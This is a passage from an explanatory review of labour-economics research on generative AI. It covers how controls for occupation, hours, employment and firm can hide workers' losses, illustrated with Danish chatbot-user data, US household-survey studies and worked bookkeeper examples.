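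The decomposition also does not establish that AI caused either part. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that postings in highly exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT's release, around the time US interest rates started to rise. To check whether the results merely reflected a decline in interest-sensitive industries, they repeated the analysis within each industry. The within-cell effect was similar, and the composition effect was smaller but still negative from the third quarter of 2023. However, the composition effect among senior jobs had already turned negative in the second quarter of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started that shift.

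## Does controlling for occupation hide moves into worse jobs?

Controlling for workers' current occupation hides any loss that comes from moving into it. To measure that loss, researchers have to follow people from one job to the next and judge whether the new job is worse, because job advertisements show what employers are looking for but not where workers end up or what they earn there. How much the hidden loss matters depends on how many people AI has moved and whether they moved to better or worse jobs. In the United States, people who leave shrinking occupations with high AI exposure often enter other shrinking ones. In Denmark, chatbot users who change occupation have tended to move up. Neither finding establishes that AI caused the moves.

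### How researchers score a job as worse

Researchers can't observe the job a worker would have had without AI, so they compare the worker's new job with the old one, usually scoring both by occupation.

The most common way to score an occupation is by its average pay. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) counts a move as upward if median earnings are at least 5% higher in the new occupation than in the old one. This score requires no data on a person's own pay, but it is the same for everyone in an occupation, so comparing workers within an occupation removes every difference in it.

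Pay varies a lot within occupations, however. In the earlier example, the 15 analysts who became clerks each lost $9 an hour, but comparing the average pay of the two occupations, $40 and $25, gives a loss of $15. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) found that about 58% of the dispersion in American workers' earnings was between people in the same industry and occupation. Someone can therefore enter a better-paid occupation and still take a pay cut. AI can also change the scores, because if the lowest-paid analysts leave, average analyst pay rises and becoming an analyst looks like a bigger step up than before. Scoring occupations by their pay before November 2022 avoids this.

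An occupation's wage premium is how much more it pays than other occupations would pay the same person. Average pay doesn't measure this, because well-paid occupations also attract people who would earn more anywhere. Researchers can estimate the premium by comparing people's pay before and after they change occupation. For the displaced analysts, the premium was $9, which is what they lost. But people who move by choice tend to go where they will do well, so a premium estimated from them may understate the loss of someone forced to move. The term can also mislead, because the "occupational wage premium" in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the occupation's average hourly wage.

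Other researchers score jobs by skill content, such as how routine the tasks are and how much analysis they involve. These scores can detect a loss before it affects anyone's pay. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model workers who learn by doing tasks beyond their current skills, so a less demanding job now means lower pay later. But skill content predicts current pay poorly, since a routine warehouse job may pay more than a junior job in publishing. The scores also usually describe whole occupations, so they miss changes within a job, such as when an employee who used to write reports now checks reports written by a chatbot.

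Song and colleagues also record whether an occupation is growing or shrinking, which affects job security and the chance of finding another job in the same field. In their data, shrinking occupations paid about $49,800 a year on average and growing ones about $71,200, so a move into a shrinking occupation often meant lower pay too. That link may weaken, because Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) predict in *Technology and Labor Markets* that AI will reverse past trends and favour lower-paid occupations. Workers who moved into growing occupations could then end up earning less. Shrinking occupations also continue to hire as people retire or leave. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 10% between 2020 and 2030, but that there would still be about 9,700 openings a year.

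None of these scores includes weekly hours, unpredictable schedules or the risk of dismissal, so a researcher could rate a move from a permanent job to temporary work as neutral.

### Moves out of shrinking occupations in the United States

Song and colleagues combined the Bureau's ten-year employment projections with the Current Population Survey from even-numbered years between 2018 and 2024. Early each year, this large US household survey asks people about their current job and their longest job of the previous year. The researchers kept only workers who started in occupations with high AI exposure, where language models, alone or with extra software, could halve the time needed for more than half of the tasks. They counted an occupation as declining if the Bureau expected its employment to fall past a threshold of 1% or 2%, depending on the year.

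About 10.1% of workers in declining occupations changed occupation in a year, the same as in stable occupations and slightly more than the 9.5% in growing ones. The groups differed more in where they went. In Song and colleagues' main result, the odds that people leaving a declining occupation entered another declining one were 5.2 times the odds that they entered a growing one, after adjusting for the size of each possible destination. The fifth column of this table gives the same ratio for the other groups, calculated from the odds the paper reports.

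| Occupation the worker left | Entered a declining one | Entered a stable one | Entered a growing one | Odds of declining over growing, adjusted for size | Entered an occupation paying at least 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% | 5.2 | 41% |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% | 3.5 | 34% |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% | 1.9 | 31% |

Without the adjustment, 38% of people who left a declining occupation entered another declining one and 28% entered a growing one. The adjusted ratio, 5.2, is much higher because growing occupations employ more people, so the model predicts more moves into them than occur. But employment is a rough proxy for vacancies. An occupation with high staff turnover has more openings than its size suggests, and if declining occupations tend to have high turnover, part of the 5.2 reflects where the openings are.

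People who left stable occupations also had high odds, at 3.5, so starting in a declining occupation made the odds about one and a half times as high. The disadvantage is real but much smaller than it appears from the headline number.

The finding that nearly 70% moved down or sideways applies only to people who went from one declining occupation to another. Of everyone who left a declining occupation, 41% entered one that paid at least 5% more, a larger share than among people who left stable or growing occupations. One likely reason is that declining occupations pay less, so more of the alternatives pay better. These percentages are predictions for white, mid-career workers whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, and they may differ for other groups.

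This design does not isolate the effect of AI. Every worker in the sample began in a highly exposed occupation, so there is no comparison group of people who left shrinking occupations with little exposure to AI. The projections also combine many causes of decline. For example, in its 2020–2030 projections, the Bureau attributes limits on programmers' employment growth to firms hiring programmers in countries with lower wages. Song and colleagues start in 2018 because they date the acceleration of transformer models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, to that year, but only one of their four survey years came after ChatGPT's release. They also find no simple relationship between exposure and projected growth, since occupations with similar exposure range from steep decline to strong growth.

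The study is still useful for judging the effect of controlling for occupation, because it records where people went after leaving exposed occupations, and many of them ended up somewhere no better.

### Losses after earlier technologies

Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated how long such losses lasted after earlier waves of technology. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports their results. They used surveys of more than 20,000 Americans in two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most, then followed people who lost jobs in them.

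Over the ten years after losing a job, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost one, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost jobs in other occupations. The 5-point difference is the better estimate of what technology added, because losing any job tends to hurt earnings. These workers also took about a month longer to find work, and their initial drop in pay was more than 3% larger. Mei and Rindels attribute this mostly to occupational downgrading, a move into more routine jobs that require less analytical and interpersonal skill. An occupation control hides this kind of loss.

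Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade, because they changed occupation more readily and moved into more analytical work. They may not have the same advantage with AI, since generative AI can do some analytical work too, and the fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found was among the youngest workers. The estimates also cover only people who already had a job. People who retrained within three years had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade, but they may have been more determined or better supported than those who didn't retrain.

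### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard have some of the best data on people who use AI, rather than people whose occupations are exposed to it. In late 2024, they and Denmark's national statistics office surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces responded. Humlum and Vestergaard linked each person's answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation.

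Chatbots were already common. About 43% of the workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% had employers who banned it. Among workers whose employer neither encouraged use nor provided a chatbot or training, about 40% had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one for work and 28% used one daily.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if not. But the gap existed before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't have caused it. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots as the comparison group. They found no effect on earnings and could rule out average effects larger than 2% by the end of 2024. The result was the same for hours and hourly wages, and for people who used chatbots every day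 or said they saved more than an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7% of users reported no effect on their earnings.

Work did change inside these jobs. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing about chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers were active. Around a third of the new tasks involved checking AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules. A score based on occupation would miss these changes because the workers kept the same job titles.

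Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard took the occupation each person held in December 2024 and counted the hours they had worked in it in each earlier month. Since ChatGPT's release, users' hours in that occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The effect was strongest among IT support staff and, to some extent, office clerks. It was absent among teachers and accountants, whose occupations require years of formal education. One would expect this pattern if chatbots help newcomers do work for which they have little training.

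Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes employed in both months. About 3 of the 12 points came from entering occupations with higher average pay. Controlling for current occupation would remove those 3 points, just as it would remove the loss of someone who moved to a lower-paying occupation. It could even turn the gain into an apparent loss if newcomers earn less than their established colleagues, as in the earlier example of clerks who became analysts at $34 an hour. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly avoid this problem in their main estimates. They compare people within the occupation they held when surveyed, but follow each person's earnings over time, so a raise that came with a move still counts.

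The 12 points don't measure AI's effect on these people, because they are a selected group. The switchers are compared with all employed Danes, most of whom stayed in their occupation, rather than with non-users who also changed occupation. People who move by choice usually do so because the new job is better, whether or not they use a chatbot. The comparison also covers only people who had a job at both dates, which leaves out anyone who left an occupation and found no new job. Switchers are loosely defined as users who had increased their hours in the occupation they held in December 2024, which could include someone who went from part-time to full-time work without changing occupation. The group's average position in the national earnings distribution hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, so the large percentage gains may have come mainly from people who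 started on low earnings.

Changing occupations could also lead people to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that people who have just started in a new occupation may find chatbots especially useful. Someone who moved into IT support in 2023 and then began asking a chatbot for help would count as a user who switched, although the switch came first. Before ChatGPT, users and non-users had similar trends in occupational change, which makes it less likely that users are just people who tend to change occupations more often, but does not settle whether the chatbot or the new job came first.

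The sample is also skewed towards upward moves. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people working in the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so the sample could include people who had moved into them but not people who had already left. Suppose AI allowed 10 people to enter customer support from jobs paying $6 an hour less, and pushed 10 others out into jobs paying $6 an hour less. The average effect across the 20 would be zero, but a survey of current customer-support staff would include only the 10 of them who gained.

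To look for people who were pushed out, Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. They follow everyone who worked there before ChatGPT's release, including people who later left. The hours of workers from the encouraging workplaces did not change relative to the comparison group, and these workers did not switch occupations more often. Total employment at the encouraging workplaces also stayed in line with the others, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. Hiring and departure rates hardly differed. The share of staff aged 22 to 25 changed by no more than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that the encouraging workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point overall fall in that share.

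These results are fairly strong evidence that Danish employers who took up chatbots had not displaced many workers by the end of 2024. They are weaker evidence about employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI without encouraging anyone to use it, because those employers are in the comparison group. The survey also could not include workplaces that had closed, or had shed all their staff in the 11 occupations, before mid-2024. An effect that lowered pay equally for users and non-users would not show up in either comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard think this unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings held steady at 20%.

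### An occupation can grow while its workers lose

Following individual workers matters even when an occupation appears to be doing well. Kogan and colleagues studied American technologies from the early 1980s to 2016 by comparing the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They call a technology labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the routine tasks, and labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. For example, automated payment systems for car parks were labour-saving for parking attendants, while software for estimating construction costs was labour-augmenting for architects. They then linked these measures to Social Security earnings records, using the occupation each worker held before the technology arrived.

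Over the next decade, the total wage bill rose 9.1% more in occupation-industry groups at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-augmenting technology than in those at the median. Most of the difference came from extra employment, and average earnings did not clearly change. But people who already worked in the more exposed groups earned 1% to 1.7% less over the next five years. Newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar incumbents had earned before the technology arrived.

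For example, an occupation might have 100 workers earning $40 an hour, for a wage bill of $4,000 an hour. After a new technology arrives, 80 of them stay and earn $39, 20 leave for jobs paying $36, and 40 newcomers join at $42. The occupation's employment and wage bill have both risen 20%, to 120 workers and $4,800 an hour, and its average pay is still $40. The original 100 workers now average $38.40, a loss of 4%, but a researcher with data only on the occupation would see growth and steady pay.

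The losses from labour-augmenting technology fell mainly on older workers and the highest earners in each job. People in the top 5% of pay for their occupation and industry lost 4.6%, while those in the bottom half lost almost nothing. Kogan and colleagues think this is because experienced workers had skills tied to the older technology.

Labour-saving technology hurt workers more uniformly, but occupational averages hid most of the damage here too. Earnings fell by about 0.4% over five years in those averages, compared with 2.2% to 2.9% in the individual records. The two figures are based on slightly different measures of earnings growth, but Kogan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to changes in who worked in the occupation. More than half of the individual loss was associated with workers changing employer and taking a large pay cut.

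These results may not apply to AI because they come from earlier technologies. Patents also show when a technology was invented, not when employers adopted it. The results for newcomers come from a small matched sample of people who chose to enter, so they may reflect who entered rather than the technology's effect. Kogan and colleagues also re-estimated the effects using only the part of each occupation's exposure that earlier inventions in other fields could predict. The losses from labour-saving technology remained, but the incumbents' loss from labour-augmenting technology was similar in size and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

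### What experiments leave out

Experiments with AI tools have produced some of the most optimistic evidence about inequality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced gained little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to management consultants and found that the quality of their work rose by about 43% for the weaker performers and 17% for the stronger half. Cruces and colleagues gave adults with different levels of education the same business problem, and AI closed about 75% of the productivity gap between them.

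Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts these results but argues that they show little about inequality in the wider economy, because everyone in each study does the same task. Such a study controls for the task by design, which is stricter than controlling for occupation. Random assignment rules out confounding, so the experiment can reliably estimate how AI changes performance on that task. But nobody in it can lose their job to the tool, move to another occupation or fail to get hired. These studies also measure output and quality, which may not translate into pay, as the Danish results suggest.

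Holding the task fixed also removes the difference between the tasks that junior and senior staff do. Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm where a new associate drafts memos and a partner manages clients. AI is much better at drafting memos than at managing clients. An experiment that asked both the associate and the partner to draft a memo might find that the associate gained more from AI, but in the firm the associate is the one whose work AI could replace. Whether the gap between them narrows or widens depends on what the firm does with the time saved, which the experiment doesn't measure.

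### Models that let workers change occupation

To predict sorting, economists need a model in which workers can respond to AI by changing occupation. Althoff and Reichardt built one in which workers differ in five kinds of skill (manual, maths, social, technical and verbal) and choose an occupation each period based on the pay, what they would learn in the job and the cost of switching. They estimated the model from a long-running survey of Americans, then used language models to assess what AI could do to each task. In the model, AI can make workers faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires.

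In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% and the ratio between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles falls by 24%. Inequality falls because of simplification, which lets less skilled workers do jobs they previously couldn't. When Althoff and Reichardt remove simplification and keep the other two effects, inequality rises slightly. When they add a cost of adopting AI, which they estimate to be highest for workers who learn least easily, average wages rise by only 0.3%, but the ratio still falls by 15%.

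The model also produces the reverse of the pattern in Kogan and colleagues' data. Occupations that gain the most workers, such as architecture and engineering, are often those where relative pay falls the most, because simplification brings in newcomers who compete for the work. Althoff and Reichardt point out that a fall in an occupation's average wage does not mean that individual workers lost, since many of them have changed occupations. Part of the predicted fall in inequality comes from narrower pay differences between occupations, so controlling for occupation would make AI look less equalising than it is in this model.

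The predictions depend on the assumption that total employment is fixed, so workers in the model can switch to a worse job but AI cannot leave them without one. The model reproduces moves between 22 broad occupational groups reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual rates, but the correlation is only 0.20 for detailed occupations. This makes the model less useful for studying moves into worse jobs, because a move from one kind of clerical work to another can bring a large pay cut without crossing a broad group boundary. Older workers' gains vary most in the model, because some have skills that AI leaves valuable and others don't.

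Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's model gives a less settled answer. Their predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that require more expertise, which widens pay differences. But AI also lowers the expertise needed to enter those occupations, which increases competition for the jobs and narrows the differences. Lichtinger writes that the net effect depends on which force is stronger and is unlikely to be the same across the economy. Both forces act through differences between occupations, so an analysis that holds occupation fixed can't show which is stronger.

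## Does controlling for hours or employment hide lost income?

AI can also cost people income without moving them to another occupation. An employer may cut a worker's hours, or someone who loses a job may not find a new one. A study that compares people who work the same hours hides the first loss, and a study that covers only people with jobs hides the second. So far there is little sign that exposed workers who keep their jobs are working fewer hours. There is more evidence that exposed workers in the United States who become unemployed now take longer to find work, though economists dispute it.

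### Earnings are hourly pay times hours

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and works 40 hours a week, for $1,200. AI takes over some of the work, and the employer cuts the job to 25 hours. Weekly earnings fall by 37.5% to $750, but a study of hourly pay would find no loss because the bookkeeper still earns $30 an hour.

A study of weekly earnings that controls for current hours could even find a gain, because it compares the bookkeeper with other people who work 25 hours. If those people earn $20 an hour, they make $500 a week, which is $250 less than the bookkeeper makes. Current hours are a bad control for the same reason that current occupation is.

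Ignoring hours causes the opposite mistake when AI lengthens the working week at fixed pay. If the bookkeeper earns a salary of $1,200 a week and the week grows from 40 to 44 hours, hourly pay falls from $30 to $27.27, but a comparison of weekly earnings would miss the loss. Hours therefore belong in the analysis as an outcome reported alongside pay, not as a control.

| What happens to the bookkeeper | Hourly pay | Hours | Weekly earnings |
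|---|---|---|---|
| The employer cuts the week to 25 hours | No change | −37.5% | −37.5% |
| The week grows to 44 hours on the same salary | −9.1% | +10% | No change |
| The bookkeeper loses the job and finds no other | No wage to compare | −100% | −100% |

### Do people work longer or shorter hours with AI?

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a US survey in which people record everything they did on one day in 15-minute blocks. It reports that between 2022 and 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI than in those at the 25th. That difference is about 11% of the average working week in the sample, and leisure fell by a similar amount.

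An effect this large seems unlikely so early. If the share of workers using AI was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, and AI changed only its users' hours, each user would have had to work 15 more hours a week. The survey also interviews different people each year, so some of the increase may reflect a change in who answered.

In a longer analysis that covers 2004 to 2023 and measures exposure from AI patents, the same increase in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. Adding occupation fixed effects reduced this to 1.15 hours. The fixed effects remove long-standing differences between occupations, such as the long hours that managers worked before AI, but they also remove any change that comes from people moving into occupations with longer hours. The smaller estimate doesn't show how much of the reduction came from each.

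Jiang and colleagues find higher hourly pay in occupations that AI complements, so the extra hours may have been paid. For salaried staff, however, they calculate hourly pay by dividing weekly earnings by the usual hours people report, and 37.5% of all respondents report exactly 40. If the bookkeeper's week grows to 44 hours but the reported figure is still 40, the calculation gives $30 an hour.

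Other studies found smaller changes in hours. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect in Denmark. In the United States, Dominski and colleagues found that average weekly hours rose by 12 minutes for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure between early 2023 and early 2026. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so the difference between them is only about half an hour a week.

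Data from one company suggest that some software developers work at more times of day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked when developers submitted or reviewed code. After they adopted AI, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the time between their first and last activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. Work outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of recorded activity. These measures overstate any increase in hours, because a developer who produces more code leaves more timestamps even without working longer.

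Some users instead report saving time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), professionals who use generative AI report that it reduces their working hours by about 2.8%, and administrative workers report a 1.9% reduction. For the bookkeeper, a 2.8% cut would be a little over an hour a week. This would benefit someone on a fixed salary who goes home early, but an hourly worker would lose about $34 a week. Whether a change in hours is a gain or a loss depends on what happened to pay and whether the worker wanted the change.

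### Leaving people out of the sample is also a control

A study of full-time workers, such as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, would exclude the bookkeeper whose week fell to 25 hours. A study that includes part-time workers can still mislead if it looks only at average hours. Suppose eight people work 40 hours a week and two work 20, for an average of 36. If AI eliminates one of the part-time jobs, the average rises to 37.8, although nobody is working longer.

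In the data used by Dominski and colleagues, the number of part-time workers fell by about 7% for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure, while the number of full-time workers barely changed. The fall in part-time jobs seems to account for most of the 12-minute rise in average hours. When Dominski and colleagues instead followed each occupation quarter by quarter, they found no rise in hours.

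The part-time share of an exposed occupation can fall even if AI is pushing its workers into part-time work. A laid-off clerk who can find only 25 hours a week in a shop counts as a part-time shop worker, which raises the part-time share of a less exposed occupation. Across all occupations, the share of people who usually work part-time rose by 0.67 percentage points over the same three years. That figure doesn't show how many part-time workers wanted full-time work or had come from exposed jobs, so it neither supports nor rules out this kind of loss.

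Restricting the sample to employed people has a similar effect on wages. Suppose two groups of 100 people start out identical, with 20 earning $15 an hour, 40 earning $25 and 40 earning $35, for a mean of $27. AI reaches one group, and 10 of its workers earning $15 lose their jobs. The remaining 90 earn a mean of $28.33, which is $1.33 more than the other group. If the 10 people without work count as earning zero, the mean for all 100 is $25.50, which is $1.50 less than the other group.

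Some studies unintentionally drop people without work. Economists often analyse the logarithm of earnings because differences in logarithms approximate percentage differences. Zero has no logarithm, so anyone who earned nothing is left out of the analysis.

Dominski and colleagues find that average real hourly earnings in US occupations rose by about 2% for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure. They attribute this to changes in who holds the jobs, because a regression that controls for individual workers' characteristics shows no change in pay (−0.09%). Full-time workers in these occupations did become older and more likely to have a degree. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the −0.09% comes from their quarter-by-quarter design, which also shows almost no change (−0.12%) at the occupation level without the individual controls. The gap between 2%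 and zero may come from the choice of design.

Unemployment figures also miss some of the people who lose out. The US household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so young people who were never hired into an exposed occupation do not count among its unemployed. Dominski and colleagues linked people's consecutive monthly interviews to look for this group. For each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure, the number of under-30s without a degree entering it each month fell by 1.45 for every 100 already there. Most of the fall was among people who had not been working. The linked sample is noisy, but the result fits their finding of fewer young workers in these occupations and no rise in young people's unemployment.

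### Bounds on the missing wages

To measure AI's effect on wages rather than income, a researcher has to account for the missing wages of people without jobs. One approach is to calculate how much those wages could change the estimate. In the example of 100 people, 10 have no wage. Suppose every wage in this market is between $10 and $35. If all 100 had worked, their mean wage would have been between $26.50 and $29.00, so the effect of AI on wages is between −$0.50 and +$2.00. The width of this range is the share of missing wages (10%) times the spread of possible wages ($25), so the range widens quickly as more people leave work.

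A narrower method, called Lee bounds, estimates the effect only for people who would have a job with or without AI. It assumes that the two groups were alike beforehand, and that AI may have pushed people out of work but did not draw anyone in. The group without AI must then include 10 people who would have lost their jobs if AI had reached them, but nobody knows which 10. If they are the lowest-paid, removing them raises that group's mean to $28.33, the same as in the AI group, and the effect is zero. If they are the highest-paid, removing them lowers the mean to $26.11, and the effect is +$2.22. The true effect is within this range, and in this example it is zero because AI displaced only people earning $15.

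If the researcher also assumes that the displaced workers earned no more than average, the upper bound falls to $1.33. The simple comparison of employed people then gives the most favourable estimate consistent with the data.

The assumption that AI draws nobody into work is doubtful for the workforce as a whole, because the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose. Calculating bounds separately by age and education would make the assumption more plausible. Lost earnings can be measured without bounds, because the 10 people earn zero even though their potential wages are unknown. Including those zeros gives the exact loss of $1.50.

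### Exposed workers who lose their jobs

US Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) study both employed and unemployed people in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They use the Current Population Survey, the same household survey as Dominski and colleagues, from 2012 to May 2026. They score each person's exposure to AI by how many of the tasks in their occupation a language model could speed up by at least half.

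Their adoption score depends on the person's industry and changes over time. They calculated the share of online job ads in each occupation that asked for AI or machine learning skills, then averaged these shares across each industry's mix of occupations. They measured adoption by industry because the people who install AI may not be those whose work it replaces. For example, a company might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that takes over from customer-service staff. The score measures demand for AI skills rather than actual use, but it is higher in industries where more firms tell the US Census Bureau that they use AI.

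Ahn and Carollo gave unemployed people the scores of their last job. For the roughly 10% with no usable occupation, they filled the gap from the person's other interviews. When that wasn't possible, they used the average for similar people who had worked in only one month of the survey. Their main analysis leaves out people who were neither working nor looking for work, so unemployed people who stop searching drop out of it.

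The changes in hours are small. Before 2023, employed people worked 0.66 more hours a week for each standard deviation of exposure. That gap has since shrunk by 0.14 hours, or about 8 minutes, which is about $4 a week at $30 an hour. Adoption was associated with 0.31 fewer hours a week before 2023, and that gap has since shrunk by 0.18 hours. The two changes go in opposite directions, so they don't show that AI has reduced hours overall. The estimates also cover only people with jobs, so a worker who goes from 40 hours a week to zero drops out of the sample.

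Wage growth slowed more clearly. Before language models spread, 12-month growth in hourly pay was 0.79 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of occupational exposure. That advantage then fell by 0.41 points. The advantage for adoption fell by 1.57 points, from 1.82. The exposure scores describe what language models can do, so the advantage before those models existed probably came from something else about office work, though Ahn and Carollo suggest that the earlier advantages may reflect productivity gains. The later slowdown could reflect AI or other changes since 2022, such as the contraction of the technology sector. The measure requires a wage in two interviews a year apart, so it too leaves out people who lost their jobs and had not found new ones.

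These regressions control for the number of vacancies per unemployed person in each occupation, to separate AI's effects from those of the business cycle. AI could reduce vacancies, in which case this control would hide part of AI's effect. But the control can't hide much of an effect on wage growth, because one fewer vacancy per unemployed person is associated with only 0.01 percentage points less growth.

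The larger changes were among people looking for work. Ahn and Carollo split workers into four groups by whether their exposure and adoption scores were above or below average. From the end of 2022 to May 2026, unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point in the group with high exposure and high adoption, which includes many software developers, lawyers and accountants. It rose by 0.4 points in the group with low exposure and low adoption. In the most exposed occupations, which make up about 4% of the labour force, it rose by 1.4 points. Most of the difference came from slower job-finding, since job-loss rates changed by similar amounts across the groups.

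Since 2023, unemployed people from the high-exposure, high-adoption group have been 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than those of the same age, sex and education from the group with low scores on both. AI did not cause all of this gap, because people in skilled office jobs already took longer to find work. Since 2012, the monthly job-finding rate has averaged 22.9% for the high-scoring group and 28.5% for the low-scoring group.

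People in the high-exposure, high-adoption group earn about $32 an hour on average, compared with $21 in the low-exposure, low-adoption group. Their share of people who had permanently lost a job rose by 7.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025–26. If AI is pushing well-paid people out of work, average pay among those still employed could understate what employers pay for the same work, which is the reverse of the earlier example.

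### The natural rate of unemployment

Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models arrived. The natural rate is the level that remains after removing the effects of booms and recessions. For each of the four groups, they separated the long-run trends in job-finding and job loss from short-term cycles, leaving out the pandemic months. They then used a standard formula:

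Natural rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

The high-exposure, high-adoption group's average monthly rates are 0.7% for job loss and 22.9% for job-finding, so the formula gives a natural rate of 3.0%. If job-finding fell to 20%, the natural rate would rise to 3.4% without any increase in layoffs.

That group contributed 0.12 points of the total rise, and the group with high exposure but low adoption contributed 0.05. People with low exposure and low adoption contributed another 0.05, which Ahn and Carollo attribute to factors such as immigration, so not all of the 0.2 points is due to AI. The estimates are very uncertain, and a lasting slump in office hiring for other reasons would produce the same pattern. Job-finding among the most exposed workers had begun to recover by the first half of 2026.

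As a second method, they extended a model in which unemployment rises when job seekers and vacancies are in different parts of the economy:

Rise in unemployment ≈ U ÷ (α × f × √(2π)) × rise in the spread of job-finding chances

Here U is the initial unemployment rate (4%), f is the monthly chance of finding a job (0.3), and α is how strongly hiring responds to vacancies (0.3). They estimate that AI increased the spread by 0.008, which implies a rise of 0.14 points, or 0.09 if α is 0.5. This adds little confirmation because they predicted people's chances with an equation whose coefficients are the same in every month, so the spread can grow only when people's characteristics change. It probably grew mainly because more job advertisements mentioned AI, not because it reflected worsening prospects for exposed workers.

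Other economists find a smaller effect or none. Atkinson, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that the fall in employment among young people in the most exposed jobs would have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, even if everyone affected had become unemployed. Ahn and Carollo's figure covers workers of all ages, so the two estimates are compatible. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's work is harder to reconcile with Ahn and Carollo's figure. Using the same household survey, they found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, extended their figures to 2026 and concluded that the labour market had weakened broadly, not because of AI.

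Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers group workers. SIEPR divides them into fifths by exposure, which would dilute a rise in unemployment concentrated in 4% of the labour force. Dominski and colleagues find no clear rise in unemployment overall, but among graduates it rises by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure. An effect limited to some skilled workers would fit most of these results, though none of them shows that AI was the cause.

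If the 0.2-point estimate is right, one more person in every 500 in the labour force is out of work. Those people lose all their pay, but average earnings across the labour force would fall by only about 0.2%, and a study of employed people would miss even that.

### When an hours control is right

Holding hours fixed makes sense when the question is about hourly pay, such as whether employers now pay less for an hour of bookkeeping. Hourly pay is usually a better outcome than weekly earnings with a control for current hours, because it doesn't compare a bookkeeper whose hours fell with people who have always worked part-time. The researcher still has to check whether the same people are working before and after AI adoption.

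Controlling for hours also makes sense if workers chose them before AI arrived. Dominski and colleagues report that 23% of workers in the least exposed quarter of occupations are part-time, compared with 8% in the most exposed quarter. Part-time workers earn less per week regardless of AI, so comparing weekly earnings without accounting for this difference could make exposure look beneficial. Controlling for hours in 2021 corrects for this without hiding a later cut in hours. It compares the bookkeeper with other people who worked 40 hours in 2021, and if those people still earn $1,200 a week, the comparison shows the full loss of $450.

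## Do industry and firm controls hide effects?

AI can also reduce workers' income by shrinking a whole firm or industry, or by leaving people at employers that pay less for the same work. Many studies compare workers only with others in the same industry or firm in the same year, which removes both kinds of loss from their estimates. Researchers have a good reason to use these controls, because they also remove the effects of interest-rate rises and other shocks that happened to hit employers exposed to AI. Within US firms, pay for new positions has fallen in exposed jobs relative to other jobs since ChatGPT's release, and firms that adopted AI have hired fewer junior staff. These are relative losses, so the total could be larger or smaller.

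### What the controls subtract

A firm-by-year fixed effect is a separate intercept for each firm in each year. Including it is equivalent to subtracting the firm's average for that year from the figure for each of its jobs. This removes anything that changed all the firm's jobs equally that year, whether the cause was AI, a lost contract or a new chief executive. An industry-by-year fixed effect does the same with the industry's average. Ordinary firm and industry fixed effects remove only lasting differences, such as one firm always paying more than another.

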